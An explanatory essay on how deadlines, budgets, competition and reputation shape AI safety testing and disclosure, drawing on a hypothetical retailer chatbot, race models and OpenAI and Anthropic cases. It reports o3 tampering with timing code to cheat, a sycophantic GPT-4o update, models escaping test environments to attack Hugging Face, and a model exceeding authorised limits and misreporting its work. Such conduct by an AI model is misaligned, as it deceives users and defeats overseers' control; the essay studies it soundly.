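# How organisational pressures shape safety testing and transparency in AI deployment

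## What is decided before an AI system is released, and who feels the pressure

Safety testing checks whether an AI system can cause harm or behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Transparency means telling people outside the organisation what the tests covered and what the results were. The European Union and some American states now require parts of both, but most of the choices still lie with the organisation that builds or deploys the system. Its managers decide how much to test, what to publish and whether to delay release when a test goes badly, and they do so under pressure from a launch date, a budget and often a competitor. They may also fear that the product will fail, that the organisation's reputation will suffer, or that a regulator will step in, and each of these fears can make them more or less careful.

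In a hypothetical case, a European retailer of household electronics wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds, deliveries and warranties. The retailer rents access to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce fluent answers) from a company in California. The retailer's engineers connect the model to its policies and customer records. The sales director wants the chatbot running before Christmas.

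The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use, but one organisation can be both. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name counts as a "provider", the Act's word for a developer. Anyone who uses a system under their own authority counts as a deployer. The retailer fits both descriptions. The Californian company developed the underlying model and made its own decisions about testing and disclosure months before the retailer signed the contract.

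### Five decisions between the plan and the launch

The retailer has to choose what to test. A safety evaluation is a test, before or after release, of whether a system can cause harm or behaves in unwanted ways. For the Californian developer, this includes checking a model for dangerous capabilities to judge whether it is safe enough to deploy or keep training (Delaney, Guest and Williams, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024). The retailer has more everyday concerns. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from a Singapore government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists five common risks. In the retailer's case, the chatbot might state the refund terms wrongly, treat some groups of customers worse than others, produce abusive or illegal content, leak another customer's address,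 or follow a user's instructions to override its safeguards.

Few companies can test all five thoroughly, so IMDA advises them to begin with the risks that matter most. It notes that organisations generally class a risk as material if a bad answer would have reputational or legal consequences. Harm to people's safety or life opportunities is another common reason. Concerns about reputation and the law therefore influence which risks are chosen before testing begins, and a harm that would embarrass nobody and break no rule can easily be left out.

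The choice of measure also affects which faults a test finds. IMDA suggests splitting a long answer into separate claims and checking each one. Suppose the chatbot's reply about returning headphones makes five claims, four of them correct, while a full answer would contain six. Its precision, the share of its claims that are correct, is four fifths. Its completeness, the share of the full answer's claims that it correctly makes, is four sixths. A retailer that measures only precision will not notice that the chatbot never mentions who pays the return postage.

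A bias audit tests whether results differ between groups, such as men and women or people of different ethnicities. If the chatbot can offer vouchers to unhappy customers, the retailer might compare how often men and women receive one, or submit the same complaint twice under different names. Managers who think the chatbot only provides information may not see the need for an audit.

The retailer also has a seemingly good reason to test very little, because the Californian developer published a system card (or model card), which reports the model's tests, risks and limits. The retailer can read the card and conclude that someone else has done the work. But the card describes only the model, and customers will use the model connected to a refund policy and a database. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up to develop testing tools, warns that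 connecting a model to existing data and systems adds points at which things can go wrong, and that much current testing stops at the model.

How long to test depends partly on what chance of missing a fault is acceptable. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in a hundred questions of a certain kind, engineers who try 100 such questions, chosen independently, have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the power of 100). With 300 questions, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. The answers also vary from one run to the next, so a single pass is weaker evidence than it seems. IMDA accepts that a company with limited resources may run part of a test set and repeat only the borderline questions, though it suggests using more resources if the results are disappointing. A manager who reads only a one-line summary cannot tell whether the chatbot passed on 100 questions or 300.

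People who do responsible AI work often do not control how much time they have for it. Companies use the term for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. In many of the studies, staff described working to timetables and budgets that product teams had set, which led to only surface-level checks.

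The retailer also has to choose who runs the tests. The engineers who built the chatbot know it best but have the most to lose from a delay. The retailer could instead use separate staff or hire a third-party assessor, an outside body with access to its systems or records. Outside testers are also hired for quite ordinary products. The AI Verify Foundation's pilot, for example, matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Paying an outside firm does not by itself make the assessment independent, since, as Deng and colleagues point out, the client chooses which assessment to commission and sets the terms. An earlier draft of California's frontier AI law, available in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from 2030, but the enacted version does not.

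Three weeks before launch, the retailer's chatbot answers 93 per cent of the test questions safely. Whether that is good enough depends on the pass mark, which IMDA advises companies to set before testing so that nobody changes it afterwards. A testing service that Singapore's government built for its own chatbots has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 per cent. A chatbot could fail 80 of those prompts and still pass, so the service's users must investigate any failure of the most serious kinds.

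If the retailer set its mark at 95, it can postpone the launch and repair the fault, launch with refunds switched off, or lower the mark. IMDA allows a company to lower the mark where, for instance, staff will check the chatbot's decisions before they take effect, provided that the company has evidence and writes the reason down. Little besides that written reason shows whether the change was honest or merely convenient.

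Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, often publish a frontier safety policy that sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. California now requires large frontier developers to have one. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the policy must cover, among other things, how the developer weighs its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model, its use of outside assessors, and its response to serious incidents. No comparable rule covers what the retailer should do about its 93 per cent.

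The last decision before launch is what safety information to publish. Disclosure is mandatory when a law requires it and voluntary when the organisation chooses it. In California, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must post a transparency report by the time they release it, according to the National Law Review. The retailer has to disclose much less. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and counts software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers as high-risk. A chatbot that explains refunds is not high-risk. The retailer's main duty is to let customers know that they are talking to a machine, a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*. Publishing test results is voluntary, so the retailer may publish all of them, a flattering selection,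 or none.

These decisions have to be made again after launch. The Californian developer may replace the model, the retailer may change its refund terms, and customers will ask questions nobody foresaw. IMDA recommends re-testing on a schedule, after informative user feedback, and after any significant change. But by January the retailer's engineers have another project, and there is no launch date to force anyone to make time for a re-test.

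### Three fears, and the two meanings of failure

"Fear of failure" can mean worry that the product will do harm, such as a chatbot giving a customer dangerous advice about a swollen battery or telling a stranger someone's address. It can also mean worry that the launch will come late or flop. A manager who worries about harm wants more tests and is willing to wait for them, while one who worries about the launch sees each extra week of testing as part of the problem, especially if a rival shop already has a chatbot.

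Both worries can apply to a single setting, such as how strict a chatbot's filters are. Stricter filters generally block more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so a product manager anxious about a flop will want them loosened where a safety engineer wants them tight. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) records that when outside firms tested the public chatbot of Singapore's Changi Airport, their list of risks included over-refusal, which means declining a relevant question that the chatbot has the information to answer.

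The two managers' interests sometimes coincide. A chatbot that misquotes refund terms harms customers and also fails as a product, so both managers would pay for tests to find that fault. They disagree about harms that are rare, slow to appear, or suffered by people who are not customers, and most of the difficult cases involve harms like these.

Fear of reputational damage can also encourage a company to test its AI system but discourage it from publishing the results. Delaney and colleagues list reputation among the reasons AI companies have to do safety research, since a good name attracts staff and customers and a large accident could ruin it. Changi Airport's operator and its tester named reputation as a key concern, alongside user safety and public trust, when they chose what to test. But a retailer that publishes a 7 per cent failure rate risks bad press that a competitor can avoid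 by publishing nothing. According to research that Deng and colleagues review, some companies adopt fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and don't address the underlying harms.

Companies can at least see how much regulators could fine them. Chen (2026) reports in *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots* that breaking the EU's transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Staff who want money for safety work often point to such risks, and Deng and colleagues found that companies start writing policies and creating posts when they expect a law. A less welcome response is symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the policies and paperwork a rule requires without changing its daily work. A company may also disclose less, or investigate less, because a written test result can later be used as evidence against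 it. Choosing not to find something out because knowing it could do you harm is called deliberate ignorance.

### Who feels which fear

Executives answer for the whole product, and some see that as a personal risk. Tse and Karimov, drawing on their work with clients rather than a formal study, describe executives who turn down AI systems they believe would help the business. Colleagues blame whoever vouched for a purchase that fails, while the company gets the benefit of one that succeeds. An executive in that position may demand more tests or prefer that somebody else sign off.

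In the hypothetical company, the product manager owns the launch date and so fears delay the most. The lawyer thinks about regulators and courts, and treats a test report as a document that either might one day demand. Investors are furthest from the testing and see all these fears in terms of lost money, whether from a missed season, a fine or a fall in the brand's value.

Safety staff worry about harm but have the least power to act on that worry. Many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe leaders resisting responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Recurring complaints include understaffing, burnout and a suspicion that the work is turning into box-ticking. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also reports emotional and moral fatigue among people whose standards conflict with their employer's incentives.

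Researchers have mostly talked to engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers. Deng and colleagues name product managers, lawyers and executives among the groups that still need study. As a result, much of what is known about decision-makers comes from those their decisions affect.

### What the evidence can show

Most of the knowledge in this field comes from interviews. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, 106 used them, with 27 participants on average. A good interview can show how a pressure led to a decision, including details such as the week a manager halved the testing time and the reason the manager gave, but it can't show how common that is. Participants are people who agreed to talk, they remember selectively, and they may blame budgets for choices that had other causes. Surveys reach more people but rely on self-reports. Most of the reviewed studies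 also concern older kinds of AI, so findings from a bank's credit model may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier companies. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have written studies of the kind they reviewed, so they have unusual knowledge of the field and some stake in it.

Leaked documents and the accounts of former employees can show who knew what and when, especially if they include a message written on the day of a decision by someone who did not expect the public to read it. But people leak when they are angry or alarmed, and they choose what to leak. Journalists rarely hear about cases in which a manager granted two more weeks for testing and nothing went wrong. Leaks can therefore prove that something happened at one company, but not that it is typical.

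Counts of public documents are attractive because anyone can repeat them. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed nine of them, or 11 per cent, as work on safety evaluations. This is a share of published papers and should not be read as a share of the companies' safety effort, because companies leave some research unpublished for commercial reasons, for security, or because nobody wants to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues call this a potentially significant limitation. They also had to correct a first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers. A missing system card is similarly ambiguous, because the developer may have run no tests or may have kept them private.

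Experiments are the best way to show that a pressure causes a change in behaviour. A researcher can give a tight deadline to a randomly chosen half of a group of managers and compare their decisions with those of the other half. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments in their collection. Anyone who relies on experiments from other areas of management research has to assume that people who judge a made-up scenario for an hour behave as they would with a career at stake.

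Economic models work out, without observation, what a company would do if it responded only to stated costs and gains. Suppose that the chatbot has a serious fault with probability p, that the fault would cost the retailer L if customers found it, and that a test costing c would certainly reveal it in time for a repair costing r. The retailer expects to lose pL without the test and to pay c + pr with it, so testing is worthwhile only when c is smaller than p(L − r). A heavier fine raises L and favours testing, while a launch date that makes delay expensive raises c and discourages it. L excludes harm to people who never complain or sue, so a retailer that follows the formula ignores that harm. Under these assumptions, the model shows the direction of each pressure but not its size, and it leaves out the possibility that a manager would prefer not to know about a fault.

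## Release deadlines and the time left for safety testing

Safety testing usually comes last in a project, because engineers cannot finish testing a system until they have built it. Suppose the retailer's team planned eight weeks to build the chatbot and four weeks to test it, with the launch fixed for 1 December. If building takes eleven weeks, only one week remains for testing. An overrun of less than 40 per cent in building has then cut the testing time by 75 per cent. This can happen without any manager deciding that safety matters less than sales, as long as nobody moves the launch date.

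Pressure from outside the engineering team often determines the release date. One source is competition, as when Google hurried out a chatbot after the success of ChatGPT. Investors can also influence the pace. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that they faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify valuations of several trillion dollars. Goldman Sachs expected spending on AI to exceed $7 trillion over five years, and the developers will have to earn that money back.

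A company also gains less from finding a fault when it tests late. By the earlier formula, a test is worth at most p(L − r). Suppose the chance of a serious fault, p, is 30 per cent and the loss if customers find it, L, is €200,000. In October the repair, r, takes €10,000 of engineers' time, so a test is worth up to €57,000. In the last week of November a repair means missing the Christmas season, which costs €250,000. That is more than the loss from the fault, so the retailer would rather launch with it. The test is now worth nothing to the retailer, although the fault is just as likely and just as harmful to customers.

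Developers can start safety work earlier by rehearsing their tests or testing unfinished versions of the system, and OpenAI has done both. Testing an unfinished version saves time only if the final version behaves in much the same way.

### A model of the race

When one company cuts its testing to launch sooner, its rivals have a reason to do the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own level of safety, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

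In a simple example, a leader has a capability of 1.0, a rival has 0.8, and each scores its capability minus its chosen safety level. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.8 and its system is certain to cause a disaster. The leader can beat it only by choosing a safety level below 0.2. If the leader chooses 0.5, it scores 0.5 and loses. If it chooses just under 0.2, it wins, but the chance of disaster is still slightly above 80 per cent.

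Whether the rival would abandon all precautions depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's system succeeds. Suppose that e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.6. The rival can overtake only with a safety level below 0.2, so winning is worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the rival has no reason to overtake.

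In general, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2, that level is 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 if enmity is 1, meaning that the rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, cutting the lead to 0.05 also cuts the safety level to 0.05, so close races are the most dangerous.

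In the model, disaster is less likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes its victory riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε times its chance of winning, or ε/n with n equally placed teams. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). With two teams, and with µ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance averages 67 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent without that knowledge and 83 per cent with it. AI developers are closer to the informed case, since they publish test scores for almost every new model.

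Competition over an ordinary product launch is less severe than the race that Armstrong and colleagues model. A company that comes second can still sell its product, and there will be another launch within months. It can often repair a fault after release. Some precautions also improve the product, so they do not reduce its score in the way the model assumes. The model also gives every team a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this assumes the disaster affects all teams equally. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company that released it faces the lawsuits, and its competitors may gain customers. One difference works in the opposite direction, because a company can escape much of the harm its product does to outsiders, whereas every team in the model suffers the disaster in full.

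Whether fear of failure slows a company down also depends on who would be harmed. In standard investment theory, the more a mistake would cost, the longer a company should wait before making a risky decision it cannot reverse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which competitors instead deploy early, however large the catastrophe would be. A company gains little from waiting if a rival's system could ruin it just as thoroughly as its own. The retailer has a reason to wait, because holding back its chatbot prevents the chatbot from giving bad advice. A frontier developer that fears a loss of human control over AI may believe that delaying its own release would not prevent it.

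### The shortened tests at OpenAI

Most of the well-known cases involve OpenAI, partly because its employees have talked to journalists and partly because it published an account of one of its own mistakes. These cases don't establish that OpenAI tests less than its competitors.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a frontier safety policy covering catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In July the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people, who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation, said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a party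 to celebrate the model.

A representative of OpenAI's testing team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the tests took one week. The representative called the timing "squeezed" but said that a week was enough. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators standing by in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the internal group that reviews the results that it would have little time. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". She acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff and said the company would allow more time in future.

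The representative also described a fallback plan, agreed with executives in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was sensible because it made acting on a bad result much easier, as the company would not have to delay the launch. But the plan depended on testers finding any problems within a week and on reviewers having time to understand them.

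Nobody quoted in the article said the tests had missed a dangerous capability, and many employees had expected the model to pass. Two former employees made the broader complaint under their own names. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders described safety work rushed to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, so he was not talking about GPT-4o.

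By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the newspaper's report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who thought the company should have been growing more cautious. The story came from eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), and its repetition by many outlets is not further evidence for it.

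Some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only two months into testing, according to Windows Central. A test lasting a few days can check for problems the testers already know about, but it is much less likely to reveal one that nobody has thought of. This matters most when the model can do things its predecessors could not.

The sources also complained about what OpenAI had tested. Some evaluations used checkpoints, versions saved before training has finished, and a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The company had also promised to fine-tune models for some tests, training them further on specialised material to find out how dangerous someone could make them. According to the Financial Times, it had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI answered that no standard required fine-tuning,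 that it documented its methods openly, and that automated testing had improved efficiency. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Published documents support the claim that outside testers had little time. OpenAI states in the system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, that METR, a research nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities, tested earlier checkpoints over 15 days. METR reported that it received a checkpoint of another model, GPT-4.5, a week before release. Short assessments can still be useful. In its 15 days of testing, METR found that o3 tried to cheat in about 1 per cent of its task attempts, for instance by tampering with the code that timed its work.

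The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the cut in testing. Testers of a later model can reuse questions written for an earlier one, and software can run thousands of them overnight, so testers may have done more in a week in 2025 than in a week in 2023. The documents don't give the hours of work or the number of testers, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the difference automation made up. Automation helps least with slow, exploratory work, like the testing that uncovered GPT-4's dangers after two months.

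### Doubts and warnings before a launch

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. Before the release, the automated tests had looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version in a trial, but some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it had used its existing tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress rather than to block a launch.

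OpenAI considered holding back the update because of the testers' impressions but chose to launch it. It finished the release on Friday 25 April 2025, saw by Sunday that something was wrong and began to restore the previous version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call". OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems like this as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence comes from impressions and the measurements look good.

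OpenAI's account does not mention a deadline or a competitor, so it is poor evidence about time pressure. It is better evidence about the burden of proof, because the company treated release as the normal outcome and people with misgivings had only a feeling to set against favourable statistics. More time might have helped them measure what they had sensed. An admission of error is more credible than a denial would be, but OpenAI chose which parts of the decision to describe.

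In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

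The New York Times saw the messages, which employees wrote before they knew how the tests would end. The messages are therefore stronger evidence than the recollections in the earlier newspaper reports. The claim that OpenAI added no security measures in response comes from workers the newspaper does not name, and the Business Standard article includes no reply from the company. Executives at a large company also receive warnings about problems that never occur, and reporters look for the warning that came true. Better monitoring might not have stopped the models. Even so, the employees had identified the stage of the work at which the incident later occurred, and the reported reason for continuing was the release date.

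In the earlier cases, OpenAI could have protected the public by postponing the release until the testers had finished. A later release date would not have been enough here, because the models did the damage before release. OpenAI would have had to use the extra time to secure the tests and set up monitoring before running them.

### Promises to wait

A frontier safety policy can protect testing from a deadline because the developer commits to conditions for release before it knows the consequences of a delay. Those conditions are hard to keep when a rival has not made a similar commitment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have rewritten their policies with that problem in mind.

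The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times report. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge whether it meaningfully increased the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

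This clause became one of the main targets of criticism in the new framework, and Fortune (2025) asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, for his views. The objection follows from the race model. OpenAI would remain somewhat stricter than the careless rival, but the rival's standard would influence how strict OpenAI was. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether it had met its conditions, and the condition about overall risk may be easy to meet. If people can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's system, a second system that gives the same help adds less danger than the first did.

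The clause can also be reasonably defended, because a developer that is alone in keeping strict safeguards may lose customers to a careless one without making anybody safer. OpenAI also promises to announce publicly if it lowers its standard, which is better than doing so silently.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others, for the industry argument that a developer that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival. If that rival is less careful, the pause could leave a more dangerous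 developer in the lead.

The decision damaged Anthropic's standing with people who had regarded it as the careful developer. In November 2026, a public statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company losing allies who had helped build it. Their complaint is understandable, because the promise mattered most in a close race, when it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic dropped it during one.

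Gan's own race model offers a way to examine the argument for dropping the promise. Three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. A developer that reaches a very advanced system sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but its speed adds to a danger that all three share, and each developer takes only part of that danger into account. In the main scenario, the developers compete and get through the most hazardous stage in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, the same stage takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

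When only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down partway, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. This suggests that acting alone helps, but much less than acting together. Gan adds that rivals' response depends on how the prize works, so they might not slow down at all in other circumstances.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. These figures should therefore not be read as forecasts. The model also keeps each developer's safety effort fixed, so it covers only the pace of development, and a manager cannot use it to decide how long to test.

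A shared rule would remove the worry about losing to a rival, but the industry does not have one. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, and within the same fortnight both released flagship models and filed to sell shares (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*). Critics can fairly call that hypocritical, but a company that wanted everyone to slow down and was afraid to go first would behave the same way. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, since each company still gains as much from going faster.

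### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in the late summer of 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it said on 7 August it was postponing the release of a model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders. Voss reports that OpenAI also paused its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that month, after researchers rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. Some business customers lost access without warning in the middle of their work.

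In late September the company withheld another model after it fell short in safety tests. OpenAI also paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

OpenAI paused training in September to deal with something that had gone wrong. Anthropic had reacted in a similar way that summer when, after disclosing breaches of its own on 30 July, it stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems. Stopping a dangerous test removes an immediate hazard, but the company also learns less about what its model can do.

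The postponement of Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI showed restraint in the sense that it acted on a harm it expected rather than one that Astra's users had caused. If Voss's account is right, the Preparedness Framework also worked as intended, because a rating under written rules led the company to stop work it wanted to continue. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the delay alongside recent incidents at both companies, which had led many experts to question their practices. After an incident, executives have reason to think that another is more likely and would do more damage to the company's reputation. The same executives might have released the model on time if there had been no incidents that summer.

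OpenAI's decision to withhold a model in September is the best example of restraint before harm. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* says the concerns were whether the model stayed within the limits of what its users had authorised and whether it reported accurately on what it had done. OpenAI tested for these problems and withheld the model because of the results. The earlier attack on Hugging Face probably played a part here too. It had shown what can happen when OpenAI's models ignore their limits, which gave managers a recent and embarrassing reason to take the results on unauthorised actions seriously.

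It would be more convincing evidence that a company puts safety before its schedule if it paused a release when a rival was about to launch and it had no recent incident to explain away. The GPT-4o case offers a small example. OpenAI said it initially held back some of the model's multimedia features in 2024 to continue its safety work, although it still launched the model on the planned date. Companies may also have delayed other products without telling anyone.

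The pauses may have set OpenAI back less than they appear to have. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the company ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. A developer can pause one training run while the rest of its research continues, so a two-week pause need not put it two weeks behind. If the setback was small, the pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when waiting meant losing a large part of the market.

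OpenAI has said that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", and in these cases they were its own people. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to withhold the model in September, but wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the information OpenAI had released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

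## Staff, budgets and authority for evaluation inside companies

Few AI products get as much attention from senior executives as the models OpenAI held back in 2026. For most products, managers determine how much testing is possible months before launch, when they set hiring plans, budgets and promotion criteria. If a company hires thirty engineers to build products and one person to evaluate them, bias audits will be short even if no executive tells staff to skip them in order to beat a competitor.

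Suppose one evaluator serves ten product teams, and each team launches something every quarter. The evaluator has about 220 working days a year for 40 launches, or five and a half days for each. If a thorough evaluation takes 15 days, the evaluator can either evaluate 14 launches thoroughly and skip the other 26, or give all 40 a quick check. Managers will probably prefer the quick checks, because the company can then claim to evaluate all its products.

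The review by Deng and colleagues is the broadest collection of evidence on these conditions, covering 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers relied mainly on interviews, but they used surveys in 28 studies and workshops in 26, and some combined several methods. They used contextual inquiry, watching and questioning people while they work, in only three studies.

In more than 120 of the studies, or about three-quarters, researchers reported that companies often gave responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. This figure includes every paper in which at least one participant raised the complaint, so it does not measure the share of companies with the problem. But the complaint recurs throughout the six years, which makes it hard to attribute to the bad luck of a few employees.

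### From volunteers to specialists

In the early studies, people often tested AI for harm on top of their regular jobs. Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Eleven volunteered for responsible AI work outside their official role, and 14 worked on it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release.

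Performance targets discouraged fairness work. Most interviewees said that managers judged them on work that brought in revenue, and those in product teams often had to express their achievements in numbers such as clicks, new users or customers lost. Those numbers don't capture the benefit of a fairness test that prevents a scandal, because nobody can count scandals that did not happen. According to one interviewee, volunteers struggled to fit the work into their performance evaluations. Volunteering also left engineers less time for work that might have led to a promotion.

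The risk of bad publicity was one of the few arguments that helped these employees. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations mostly acted under outside pressure, especially from alarming media coverage. Some interviewees used this by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", a reference to the American investigative news organisation. Employees could get money for testing this way, but only for harms that a journalist might notice.

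For *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 10 large companies and surveyed 267. They found that many teams looked for bias only after someone outside the company had reported it.

*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist designed with the help of 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, through 14 interviews and 27 workshops. Fairness work at these companies often followed no set process and depended on a few passionate individuals. The checklist was meant to give these employees more support. With it, an engineer who wanted to run a test could at least point to a company document that called for it.

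However, a checklist does not give the engineer more time, and the participants expected it to work only if it fitted their routines and the company's culture supported it. Madaio and colleagues cite aviation as a warning. Pilots missed critical actions because they skipped or combined items on their pre-flight checklists when they thought other checks made them redundant.

Companies have since turned much of this volunteer work into regular jobs. In studies from 2023 onwards, Deng and colleagues found people working as responsible AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and many practitioners described established procedures for fairness testing. Before 2022, many practitioners had never heard of the free software for measuring bias, but now they were using it and adapting it to their own products. Performance incentives had once discouraged this work, but some employees' targets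 now included documenting tests.

The best evidence that attitudes changed comes from Vaast's study in the review. Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same people again in 2023, and they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A change of participants cannot explain this result, but a change in attitudes need not mean more testing. Other comparisons are weaker because early researchers often talked to ordinary developers, while some recent ones recruited fairness specialists, who are more likely to have a testing procedure. This difference may account for part of the apparent improvement.

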